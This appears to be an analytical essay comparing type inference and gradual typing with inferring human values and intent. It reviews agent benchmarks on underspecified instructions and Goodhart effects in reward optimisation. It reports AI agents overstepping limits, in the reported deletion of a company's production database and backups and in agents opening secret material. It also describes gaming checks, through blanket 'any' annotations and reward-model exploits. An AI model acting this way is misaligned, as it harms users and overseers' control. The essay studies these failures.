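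Knowing someone's bias can help an observer infer what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person stands near a hole, with rewards in different directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who knows that the person is an optimist can infer which reward they prefer. An observer who wrongly assumes that the person is rational might infer that they don't mind falling in.

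Designers could also make a more general assumption, such as that anything a person keeps trying to stop doing is a mistake. This gives the right answer for the smoker and rules out the explanation with the signs reversed. But it would also lead a system to hide the brushes of a woman who loves painting and keeps resolving to give it up because her family disapproves. We can tell the two cases apart because we know something about cigarettes, painting and disapproving families, and an algorithm would need that knowledge too.

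### Why type inference has an easier problem

If `f` adds 1 to its argument, `f("3")` is an error in Python, whatever the programmer had in mind. In JavaScript, the equivalent call turns the 1 into text and returns `"31"`. Whether the function and the call conflict therefore depends on the interpreter. A type checker can identify the conflict because it is built for a particular language whose rules are known. Without such rules, someone could defend any program by inventing an interpreter that made it work, much as we can make any reward fit a person's behaviour by inventing a suitable planner.

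Python's rules have no equivalent in the smoker's case. Any behaviour fits some combination of planner and reward, so his behaviour alone can never produce a contradiction. We can call his smoking a mistake only if we already know something about what he wants or how he plans.

Even with type inference, choosing which line to change requires assumptions about the programmer, but researchers can test these against the programmer's next version of the code, as they did with the student programs. By contrast, if the smoker eventually stops, his behaviour won't show whether he has overcome a craving or no longer enjoys cigarettes.

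## Missing annotations and clarifying questions

Someone observing the smoker needs information that his behaviour can't provide. Code can also leave things open, and a programmer can then state them in an annotation. But people annotate only part of what they mean, so a tool that reads annotations also needs a rule for when they are missing.

Suppose a programmer annotates `price` in the `discount` function but not `rate`. The programmer may have a definite type in mind and have left it out, or `rate` may accept values of several types. Algorithm W assumes there is one type to find and infers it from the code, while gradual typing treats the type only as unknown and leaves the check until the program runs.

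### The unknown type

Jeremy Siek and Walid Taha introduced gradual typing, in which a parameter without an annotation has the unknown type, written `?`. *Gradual Typing with Unification-based Inference* (Siek and Vachharajani, 2008) requires that adding annotations moves type checking earlier, and that the checker catches every type error in a fully annotated program before the program runs.

Here is an example in an imaginary gradually typed Python:

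```
def add1(x: int):
    return x + 1

def pass_on(y):
    return add1(y)

pass_on(3)        # runs
pass_on("ten")    # fails when it runs
add1("ten")       # rejected before it runs
```

The checker compares types using a relation called consistency, written `~`. Two types are consistent if they agree wherever both are known:

```
int ~ ?                   consistent
? ~ str                   consistent
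int ~ str                 not consistent
(int → ?) ~ (? → str)     consistent
(int → ?) ~ (str → ?)     not consistent
```

If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Consistency must not be transitive in this way. Text is consistent with `?`, and `?` is consistent with `int`, so transitivity would make text consistent with `int`, and the checker would have to accept `add1("ten")`. The same argument works for any two types, so the checker could never reject anything. Siek and Vachharajani point out that earlier attempts to mix the two styles of typing ran into this problem because they used subtyping, which is transitive.

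The drawback of dropping transitivity is that an unknown type can hide a conflict. In `pass_on("ten")`, the text can go into `y` because the type of `y` is unknown, and `y` can go into `add1` because it might hold an integer. The conflict appears only when the program runs and a check on entry to `add1` finds text instead of an integer.

Functions are harder to check than integers, because no runtime system can try a function on every possible input. If annotated code requires a function of type `int → int` and unannotated code supplies one, the system wraps the function to check each result. A check may then fail much later, deep inside the annotated code. To make the error message useful, the system records which side supplied the function and blames that side. Philip Wadler and Robert Findler proved that the well-typed parts of a program are never blamed.

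### Unknown does not mean anything goes

Siek and Vachharajani show that treating each `?` as a type variable and solving for it by unification, though simpler, rejects some programs that can run correctly. In their first example, a function passes its input `a` either to a routine that needs an integer or to one that needs a truth value, depending on a setting. Unification must give `a` a single type, which would require `int` to equal `bool`, so it rejects the function. But the function works as long as callers pass a value that suits the setting.

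Their second example has the opposite fault:

```
let f (x : int) (g : ? → ?) = g x
```

If each `?` becomes a type variable, nothing determines the type of the result, so `f` appears to return any type the caller chooses. It actually returns whatever `g` returns. If `g` is the identity function, the result is an integer, and a caller expecting a boolean gets a runtime error. Siek and Vachharajani's method instead makes the solution for each variable as informative as any type that constrains it, so the result of `f` keeps the type `?`.

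A gap in what someone has stated can mean that anything works or that nobody has specified what works. A caller is entitled to choose freely only in the first case.

### What the runtime checks cost

*Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?* (Takikawa, Feltey and colleagues, 2016) measured how much the checks slow programs down. It tested 12 programs in Typed Racket, where programmers annotate whole modules at a time, with every combination of annotated and unannotated modules. One program, which finds the longest text that two strings share, has six modules and therefore 64 versions.

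The fully annotated version of this program took 0.7 times as long as the version without annotations, because the compiler could use the types to produce faster code. But some partly annotated versions were up to 105 times slower than the original. A programmer who began by annotating the module `label` would make the program 88 times slower. Annotating a second module, `structs`, would make it 104 times slower than the original, and annotating three more would hardly help. Only the sixth would make the program fast again. The modules constantly exchange data, and every exchange between an annotated module and an unannotated one needs a check.

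Later work has reduced this overhead. *Sound gradual typing only mostly dead* responds to Takikawa and colleagues with results from Pycket, a compiler that optimises Racket programs while they run, but acknowledges that performance problems remain. *Corpse Reviver* (2020) notes that even with methods that speed up the runtime checks, the worst cases were still at least ten times slower. Other designers use lighter checks with weaker guarantees. Vitousek, Siek and Chaudhuri (2019) found that such checks made Python programs up to six times slower, and designed an analysis to remove the redundant ones. According to *Gradual Soundness* (2022), experience with Static Python, a version of Python used in production, suggests that a good compiler can eliminate the overhead of light checks.

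Slow type checks also affect what programmers choose to state. *Efficient Selection of Type Annotations for Performance Improvement in Gradual Typing* (2026) observes that slow checks discourage people from using gradual typing, since they can easily regain the speed by deleting their annotations.

### Agents and unstated limits

People who instruct an AI agent also state only part of what they want. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent had a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent reportedly deleted the company's production database and backups. The user had meant the agent to stay in staging, but the instruction didn't enforce that.

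Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of omission in *AM-Bench*. They wrote a full request for each of 48 practical tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting file permissions, then made six variants of each request in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input), for 20,160 runs. They judged every run against the full request, including any constraints missing from the version the agent received.

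| Request | Completed the task | Kept within the limits | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Without a goal, agents seldom finished, and they asked a question in nearly a third of runs. Without the constraints, they finished as often as before and asked a question in about one run in twenty, but none of the finished runs kept within the constraints.

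The problem may not show in the finished work either. In one task, the agent had to write a report on a website's access logs. Huang and colleagues compared 12 reports by one DeepSeek model, six from full requests and six from requests with ambiguous constraints. All 12 were byte-for-byte identical, although in some runs the model had also opened secret security material.

### Could the agents have known?

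Whether these results show a failure of inference depends on what the agents could have found out. In the meeting task, the full request forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool descriptions include warnings that these are private and not needed. The variant with missing constraints omits the warnings and includes an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that followed this instruction by opening the packet failed the check.

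The rules for constructing the variants allowed invitations like this one, so the 4.7% mostly shows what agents do when they have no evidence of a limit. It is a poor measure of how often they overlook limits they should have guessed. The ambiguous variant is a somewhat fairer test because the meeting request still forbids clearly secret material, although the tool descriptions make the packet sound like part of the job.

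Ji and colleagues' benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code. They reworded each instruction to vary how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do, which gave 2,208 instructions. When agents acted, they affected the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the system. Across all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

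The description of the target mattered most. When the instruction named one object precisely, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", they did so in 8.6%. Better inference from the instruction couldn't have solved this, because the wording fitted each candidate equally well. More often than not, the agents picked one anyway. OCaml also picks one when `r.x` is ambiguous, but it gives a warning.

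Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the possible damage made hardly any difference. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would be contained and 64.0% of runs where it would spread to shared or production systems. According to Ji and colleagues, this is because a vague target gives the agent something specific to ask about, such as which of three old branches the user means, while the danger of a command doesn't reveal any particular missing fact.

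How often an agent asks also depends on the model and the tool it runs in. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own coding tool but 10.5% in another, and Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's tool makes asking an obvious option. Most of these models are small, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the differences matter more than the exact rates.

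Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, did the reverse. Their agents couldn't ask anything, but could discover every hidden requirement by exploring their environment. In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's wireless earphones so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one ear. Connecting the earphones isn't enough, because the phone is sending different sound to each ear and its balance is set far to the right, so one person would hear very little. An agent that checks the audio settings can find and fix both problems.

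The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so this score doesn't mean the model would fail half of ordinary requests. The failures are still informative because agents often acted without checking a calendar or a setting that would have revealed the requirement. A type checker, by contrast, reads the whole function before it reaches a conclusion.

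### Why a missing limit prompts no question

A missing goal stops an agent's work, but a missing limit doesn't. An agent that has a file but no idea what to produce from it can't take the next step, so it has a reason to ask. Similarly, OmniML reports an error when nothing determines the type of `r.x`. But when nothing in a function restricts a type variable, inference finishes without an error and puts "for all" in front of the variable. An agent that nobody has told about a limit can likewise complete every step of its task.

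This conclusion is correct for the identity function because its code contains every operation that could cause a type error. If none of them restricts the input, any input is safe. But a request doesn't contain everything its author would object to. An agent that treats a missing limit as permission makes the same mistake as a caller who assumes the unsolved variable in `f` can be any type.

Gradual typing can leave a type unknown and check at the last moment because someone has annotated the other side of the boundary. When the text reaches `add1`, the annotation requires an integer. An agent that treats unstated limits as unknown can't do the same check before opening a file, because the missing limit is what it would need to check against.

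It can instead ask for permission before each risky step, and many coding agents have a mode for this. But frequent checks burden people as well as programs. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests, and that "approval fatigue" was a reason for introducing a more automatic mode. The figure alone doesn't show that people approve without reading, since most of the actions may have been fine. Still, a user who tires of the questions can switch them off, much as a programmer can delete annotations that slow a program down.

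Answering the questions that agents already ask would help mainly when the goal is missing. The agents in AM-Bench never got a reply, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the full request. The share of runs that finished within the limits rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Even 3.2% may be too high, because the estimate ignores any violation that came before the question.

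### Asking about cases where the candidates differ

If people will answer only a few questions, a system should choose ones whose answers make a difference. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, present a method called TiCoder for doing this when a language model writes code. The model produces several candidate programs and several possible tests, each consisting of an input and an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and scores the test by

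$$\frac{\min(n_{\text{pass}},\, n_{\text{fail}})}{\max(n_{\text{pass}},\, n_{\text{fail}})}$$

where $n_{\text{pass}}$ and $n_{\text{fail}}$ are the numbers of candidates that pass and fail it. The score is 1 if the test splits the candidates in half and 0 if they all give the same result. The user sees the highest-scoring test and answers whether the program should behave that way. TiCoder then discards the candidates that disagree with the answer.

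*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example of an instruction that needs a clarifying question, "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, the user might want `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, which keeps one copy of each number, or `[1, 3, 4]`, which leaves out any number that appeared twice. Suppose five of eight candidate programs return `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and three return `[1, 3, 4]`. Asking about `[1, 2, 3]` would not help, because all eight return it unchanged. Asking whether `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` should become `[1, 2, 3, 4]` scores 3/5, and either answer eliminates every program with the wrong interpretation.

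Like the first kind of question in L*, this asks about a single case, which most people find easier to judge than a whole rule. A system could do the same with the baker. Her two possible rewards differ on what she should do if a charity starts collecting bread from the back door, so the system could ask her about that long before any charity turns up. Asking about tonight's half-price sale wouldn't help, because both rewards give the same result there.

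Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. They judged correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time when it first asked them two yes-or-no questions. They also reported much less mental effort. The study was small, and the researchers picked tasks for which the model could write useful tests and made sure each test would eliminate one or two of the faulty programs. The result therefore shows how much good questions can help, but it doesn't measure how often a system will find them.

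In a third version of the task, the programmers had to supply the expected output themselves. They judged correctly 64% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than without TiCoder. One question was about a function that finds the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list `[1, 2, 4, 6]` the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown that answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. TiCoder then discarded the correct program, because it treats the user's answer as correct.

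The method also asks only about differences between the candidates, so it misses any mistake they all share, however carefully the user answers. Suppose a user requests a discount function and every candidate computes `price - price * rate`. For a price of 100 and a rate of 20, they all return −1900, so a test of that case scores 0 and goes to the bottom of the list. A crash in one candidate wouldn't raise the score, because TiCoder leaves crashes out of the count. The user would probably object to a negative price at once, but nothing in the ranking prompts the system to bring it up. Similarly, if all of an agent's plans for a task involve opening the validation packet, comparing the plans won't prompt it to ask whether it may.

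### When the annotation is wrong

Lahiri argues that AI systems should help users turn informal requests into specifications that a machine can check, ranging from a few tests to full mathematical statements. The main obstacle is checking the specification itself. A program can be checked against its specification, but only the user can say whether the specification matches what they want.

People also approve specifications that leave something out. In one of Lahiri's examples, a language model wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result have no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, because the specification doesn't require the result to include all the shared elements.

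An automatic method found the gap by taking a test with a known correct output, changing the output to something wrong, and checking whether the specification rejected it. Applied to the whole set, the method revealed three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two that contained copying errors. It needs correct outputs to start from, so the user still has to confirm examples, but that is all the user has to do.

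Types can be wrong too. When a TypeScript program uses a library written in plain JavaScript, the types usually come from a separate declaration file, which someone may have written by hand. The compiler uses this file without checking it against the library's code. If the file declares that `discount` returns text when it actually returns a number, the compiler will reject correct code that subtracts one discounted price from another and accept faulty code that tries to capitalise one. By contrast, the checker could compare the signature of `size` with the function's body and reject a mistake.

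A gradual type system with runtime checks would at least detect when the library returned a number. But it would blame the library, because the blame rule treats the annotation as correct. Wadler and Findler's theorem concerns which side of a boundary broke the stated type, so it doesn't address whether the programmer stated the wrong type.

A value learner that accepts statements from people faces the same choice. Suppose the baker tells a system never to sell bread below cost, although her half-price sale does so nearly every evening. She may be breaking her own rule, or she may have been thinking only of fresh bread. If the system treats her statement as certain, it will cancel the sale. It could instead ask her about the ten loaves left at closing time, since the two readings of her rule differ there.

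## Where the parallel with human intent breaks down

Asking the baker about ten leftover loaves helps only if she has an answer, and only if her answer is the right standard for the system. Type inference rarely has to worry about either condition, which matters for an argument that the comparison with value learning invites. Type inference reliably recovers constraints that programmers left unstated, so perhaps value learning can recover unstated wants in much the same way. For that to follow, at least five things would have to be true of both:

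1. The candidate answers come in a form that makes inference possible.
2. People use the answer to check things, so an error in it does limited harm.
3. The thing under study stays the same while someone studies it.
4. Somebody has the authority to say what the intention was.
5. Behaviour settles what would count as correct.

Types meet most of these conditions fairly well. Even a program's behaviour doesn't establish what the program should do, but type inference can work without that information.

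### Nobody designed human values for inference

ML's designers chose its type system so that inference would work, even though this meant rejecting some working programs. But nobody has shaped what people want to make it easier to infer from their behaviour.

The best objection is that researchers built tools that infer useful types for Scheme and Erlang, though the designers of those languages weren't planning for type inference either. But soft typing for Scheme falls back on runtime checks, and Dialyzer, the tool for Erlang, misses many faults. The tools' builders could also rely on the exact rules of each language, whereas the human planner is unknown.

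People's wants are less hidden than this suggests, because we often benefit when others can predict us. We explain ourselves, follow customs and put up signs. But we do this for people who already share our background knowledge, such as what a shop is, and we stop when it doesn't suit us. For example, a customer who would pay twice the price for a loaf has a good reason to hide this from the baker.

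### Checking and optimising

Programmers have no reason to look for gaps in a type checker, but a system that maximises a learned reward tends to find the cases where that reward is too high. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose the bakery uses one program to generate pricing plans and another, called a reward model, to predict how the baker would rate each plan. A few plans exploit a gap in the reward model, for example by using a negative discount to charge regular customers six times the normal price.

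| Kind of plan | Share of plans | Score | True value to the baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 60% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 39.9% | 8 | 8 |
| Exploits a gap | 0.1% | 20 | −100 |

If the system generates *n* plans and picks the highest-scoring one, it picks an exploit whenever the plans include at least one. The chance of that is $1 - 0.999^n$.

| Plans compared | Chance of picking an exploit | Average score | Average true value |
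|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1 | −2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 15.6 | −60.3 |

A little searching helps because it replaces dull plans with good ones. Further searching keeps raising the score but does increasing damage. If the baker instead wrote the plans herself and used the score only to reject poor ones, an exploit would probably get past the same faulty reward model less than once in a thousand plans.

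According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar decline in language models. Optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a better reward model.

The decline can be worse when the rare errors are larger. If no score were wrong by more than 1 point, the system's choice would be at most 2 points worse than the best plan available, however many plans it compared. In the bakery, the score for an exploit is wrong by 120 points. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as very large errors become more common relative to real differences in value, extra optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

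Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more general result about agents that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. Under the conditions of their theorem, almost any such goal leads a sufficiently capable agent to outcomes far worse than random behaviour would, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. For example, a humanoid robot with a random, untrained controller will fall over, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximised some arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest. The theorem doesn't cover systems that learn to imitate people's actions, because those systems aren't judged by outcomes.

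Types can become targets too. If someone tells an AI agent to make a TypeScript program's type errors disappear, the agent can annotate everything as `any`, which switches the checks off. So the difference lies in how people use the inferred type or reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes using a score to decide whether to show or reject an output from training the model to produce high-scoring outputs, and warns that such training can amplify errors in the reward. The first use is gentler, but it also becomes a search for high scores if the system keeps generating new outputs until one scores well.

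Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can produce good outcomes as well as avoid catastrophe, much as comparing five plans works better here than comparing one or a hundred. A quantiliser limits optimisation in another way, by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary options. If it picks from the top 40% of the bakery's plans, it chooses an exploit once in 400 times and the average true value is 7.7. If it picks from the top 1%, one choice in ten is an exploit and the average falls to −2.8. To choose the fraction, the designers therefore need some idea of how common exploits are, which they can't learn from the scores alone.

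### People change when a system models them

Acting on an inference about people can change how they behave, whereas inferring a function's type doesn't change what it returns. The call `discount(100, 0.2)` returns 80 either way. Suppose the baker would hold her half-price sale on 60% of evenings if left to herself. A system schedules the sale every evening, and she bothers to cancel it on only half of the evenings when she'd rather not have it. The record then shows a sale on 80% of evenings, so a system that learns from it will overestimate how often she wants one. Her customers may also start to hesitate before buying if they notice that the shop offers discounts to people who do.

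In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that AI systems can even change what people's values mean. Suppose designers train a system to get users' consent before it does anything important, and define consent as explicit approval. Later, users form a bond with the system and approve things they would otherwise have refused. They have consented in the original sense, but we might doubt that they chose freely. The designers had no reason to distinguish explicit approval from free choice when they wrote the rule.

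Programs change too, and a checker then reads the new version. A value learner could similarly keep updating on new behaviour. Spizzirri replies that it would never catch up, because its own actions would keep changing the preferences it is trying to learn. That seems too pessimistic when change is slow or has other causes, since an updated estimate will then usually be close enough. The problem is harder when the system causes the change. If the baker comes to prefer nightly sales, she may have discovered that she likes them, or she may have grown tired of cancelling them. By updating, the system can learn what she prefers now, but not whether it should have changed her mind.

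### More than one author

The programmer who wrote `discount` can usually say what it was for. Now suppose three partners own the bakery and disagree about what to do with leftover bread:

```
Partner 1:   sale    >  charity  >  staff
Partner 2:   charity >  staff    >  sale
Partner 3:   staff   >  sale     >  charity
```

Two of the three partners prefer the sale to the charity, two prefer the charity to giving the bread to the staff, and two prefer the staff to the sale. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox. No reward function can represent them, because it would have to score the sale above the charity, the charity above the staff, and the staff above the sale. Observing the partners more closely won't help, because each partner's own wishes are consistent.

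Software has several authors too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes how developers use surveys, prototypes and focus groups to gather the intentions of everyone with a stake in a program. This works reasonably well because clients usually have a way to settle disagreements, and those who dislike the result can often use something else. It is much less clear who could settle a disagreement about what an AI system used by millions of people should value.

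One person's judgements can conflict as well. Suppose the baker can't decide whether to open on Sundays, when the neighbourhood needs bread, or stay at home with her daughter. If the two options were equal in value, a slight increase in takings should settle the matter, but it doesn't. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values have no common measure. If Berlin is right, a reward function can't fully represent the baker's values, because it gives every option a number and any two numbers can be compared.

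One answer is to keep several reward functions and let some options remain incomparable. Spizzirri objects that the system still has to act, so it must weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. But choosing arbitrarily isn't always a failure. People often do this when two options are acceptable and neither is better, and few of us would say they have betrayed their values.

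In this respect, a type is a better model than a reward, because it allows many inputs without ranking them. The three partners can't agree on a ranking, but they might all accept a rule against selling yesterday's bread as fresh. A system could learn the limits they all share and leave the ranking to whatever procedure they use to settle other disputes.

### Plus and quus

Even a single author with consistent wishes may not leave enough evidence of what would be correct. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke set out a famous argument for this, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

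$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All her past answers fit quus as well as plus. The sceptic says she should answer 5 if she wants to use "plus" as she always has. Kripke agreed that the suggestion was wild, but asked what fact about her rules it out. Giving her a more general rule, such as "count the two groups together", doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

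The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses how we could know that someone meant plus rather than quus, a function that matches plus on every sum she has done but gives a different answer for 68 + 57. A popular reply looks at what she was disposed to do as well as what she did. She would have said 125 if anyone had asked her earlier, so she meant plus. One problem is that her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, and a new version of quus could differ from plus only for those. Simon Blackburn compares her with a glass, which is fragile enough to break on a distant star even though nobody can take it there. Perhaps she would likewise give the right sum if she could get that far. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could break there without becoming a different sort of thing, whereas she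 might need a brain the size of the universe.

The other problem is accounting for mistakes. Suppose a man always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. If he means whatever function he is disposed to compute, then we can't call this a mistake, because 28 is the correct answer in a kind of addition without carrying. In 2020 Jared Warren proposed counting only the stable dispositions that people show in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and sober. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that someone who reliably gives the sum in such conditions might still mean some other function and be getting it wrong. It is hard to see how to rule out every such function without building "she means addition" into the definition of normal conditions. Value learning has the same difficulty when the planner is unknown.

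Java's `+` operator is very like quus when it adds values of type `int`, which holds whole numbers up to 2,147,483,647. It agrees with ordinary addition for small numbers but departs from it for large ones, so adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648. This behaviour, on the same type, would be a serious bug in a program that counts money, but programs that turn text into index numbers for fast lookup often rely on it.

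### What makes −1900 a mistake

We know all the dispositions of `discount`, because the code determines its result for every price and rate. But we still can't tell from them whether −1900 is a mistake.

*Computational Intention* (Turner, 2020) distinguishes a theory of a program from a specification for it. If someone finds a program on a scrap of paper, runs it on various inputs, and guesses that it computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, that guess is a theory of the program. If the program then returns something else, the person should revise the theory. A programmer who sets out to compute the greatest common divisor can use the same mathematical statement as a specification, and if the program then returns something else, the programmer should revise the program.

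The statement "the result lies between zero and the full price" is false as a theory of what `discount` does, because the function can return −1900. If we treat the statement as a specification instead, the same output shows that the function needs to check its inputs. More runs can't make the statement a specification, because someone has to decide to hold the function to it.

Inverse reinforcement learning produces a theory of a person, so researchers revise the inferred reward when the baker does something unexpected. But if a company gives that reward to an AI system as its goal, the reward becomes a specification, and engineers who find a mismatch between the reward and the system's behaviour will revise the system. Turner describes the same shift in ordinary software development. Developers revise their theory of what clients need until it is stable, at which point it is, in Wittgenstein's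 phrase, "hardened into a rule". Any error left in the theory becomes part of the standard. Clients can still complain and have the specification changed, so an AI system should leave people a similar way to change its goal.

### From facts to norms

Spizzirri bases a more general argument on David Hume's observation that facts alone never entail what ought to happen. When someone prefers one AI answer to another, the choice might reflect a moral conviction, a whim, a wish to fit in, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence the system. Spizzirri argues that collecting more records of such choices can't show which ones a system ought to respect, because the records describe only what people chose.

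The logic is sound, but type inference has the same gap, and a language's designers close it by deciding what counts as a type error. An algorithm can then work out the rest from the code. A value learner could similarly start from a premise such as "help people get what they would still want after thinking it over", and then look for evidence of what they would want. Spizzirri objects that such a premise is itself a value judgement. That is true, so designers should state the premise openly and defend it, but it doesn't show that every such premise is bad.

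Spizzirri accepts that current methods are very useful in practice, and claims only that they can't stay reliable as systems become more capable and independent. Spizzirri proposes instead that systems develop values through interaction, as children do, but concedes that checking whether such values are genuine would be at least as difficult as checking specified ones. It is therefore hard to see why the new risks would be easier to manage.

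Abram Demski's research agenda *Learning Normativity* starts from the fact that people can learn norms without a reliable standard. For example, children learn to speak correctly from adults who make mistakes and can't state most of the rules of grammar. Demski wants AI systems to learn what people want in a similar way, without treating any one kind of feedback as final.

Suppose the baker approves or rejects the system's plans each evening, but on Fridays she is tired and approves everything. The system should learn to give her Friday approvals less weight. It might learn this if she later says she wasn't paying attention, but she could be wrong about that too, so the system also needs a way to judge her remarks. Each method of interpreting feedback seems to need feedback of its own, without end. Demski hopes that a single learner could handle all these levels, and that people could correct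 how it reasons as well as what it concludes.

In a review written with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Jérémy finds the agenda thought-provoking but points out that the regress remains unsolved. Demski tried a design made of layered quantilisers, but it couldn't fully reinterpret the feedback it received. A learner that judged its own learning would stop the regress, but its conclusions would depend heavily on its starting assumptions. Jérémy also objects that language has no single correct usage, since journalism and fiction, for instance, follow different norms. The example still seems to hold, because children also learn which norms apply where, but a system would have to do the same for many norms, which makes the task larger.

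### The case from shared background

The strongest argument against this pessimism is that people constantly infer each other's norms from very little evidence. In ordinary life, they don't suspect a friend who says "plus" of meaning "quus". A new assistant who sees the baker throw away one mouldy loaf won't conclude that she always throws away the third loaf on the shelf.

The philosopher David Lewis thought we were right to interpret people as adding rather than quadding. Quadding is the same as adding until the numbers get big, when it means doing something different, so Lewis considered addition a more natural thing to intend. Critics object that a speaker doesn't work out what she means by asking which rule is most natural. But a value learner has to infer what someone else means, and a preference for natural rules may be a good guide to that even if it doesn't explain what meaning is.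 This preference still wouldn't settle everything, since a smoker's true reward and its exact opposite can be almost equally simple.

Kripke's answer to the sceptic also relies on what people share. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, we can judge that someone means green by "green" if she uses the word as we do. The assistant learns quickly from the baker because they already react to mould in much the same way.

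Language models trained on human writing have much of this background. Type inference can't recover the range of `rate`, but a language model that reads the names `discount`, `price` and `rate` could probably suggest "between 0 and 1". The models that restored missing Python annotations used names and conventions in this way, often successfully. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues requires designers to supply a great deal of information about what they want, but they may not have to supply it all themselves. A large collection of human writing contains a lot of information about what people want, although nobody wrote it as a specification.

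The best model in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test met every unstated requirement in just under half of the scenarios, although these were designed to be difficult.

A model can also use the same words as people without sharing their concepts. *Concept Alignment* (2024) argues that language doesn't fully determine meaning, so we should look for shared concepts beneath it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, connect this worry with Kripke's example. In their experiments, models trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Someone who understood addition would also make more slips with longer numbers, but we would expect a gradual decline. Six known remedies changed the point at which accuracy collapsed but did not prevent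 the collapse. These experiments are weak evidence about the arithmetic of the strongest current systems, but they show that good performance on familiar cases can hide a failure to learn the rule.

Barman and colleagues add that other people continually correct a speaker's usage, whereas a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgements. Developers could narrow this difference by letting people correct a system while it is in use. The system would again have to interpret what people meant by their corrections, but one with a good understanding of people would do this from a better starting point than one with a blank reward function.

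Shared background helps most in ordinary situations, where people have written a lot about what they want and mostly agree. Optimisation tends to lead away from those situations. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) warns that an advanced machine may find a new reading of a rule that is technically valid but that people wouldn't approve of. Even a model that has learned the usual reading well may give too high a score to an unusual plan that nobody has ever discussed.

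The bakery's pricing plans give a rough estimate of the benefit of better judgement. Suppose the reward model's knowledge of people lets it recognise nine exploits out of ten and score them correctly. Then only one plan in 10,000 is an undetected exploit. If the system compares 1,000 plans, the chance that it picks such a plan falls from 63% to 9.5%, but if it compares 10,000, the chance is 63% again.
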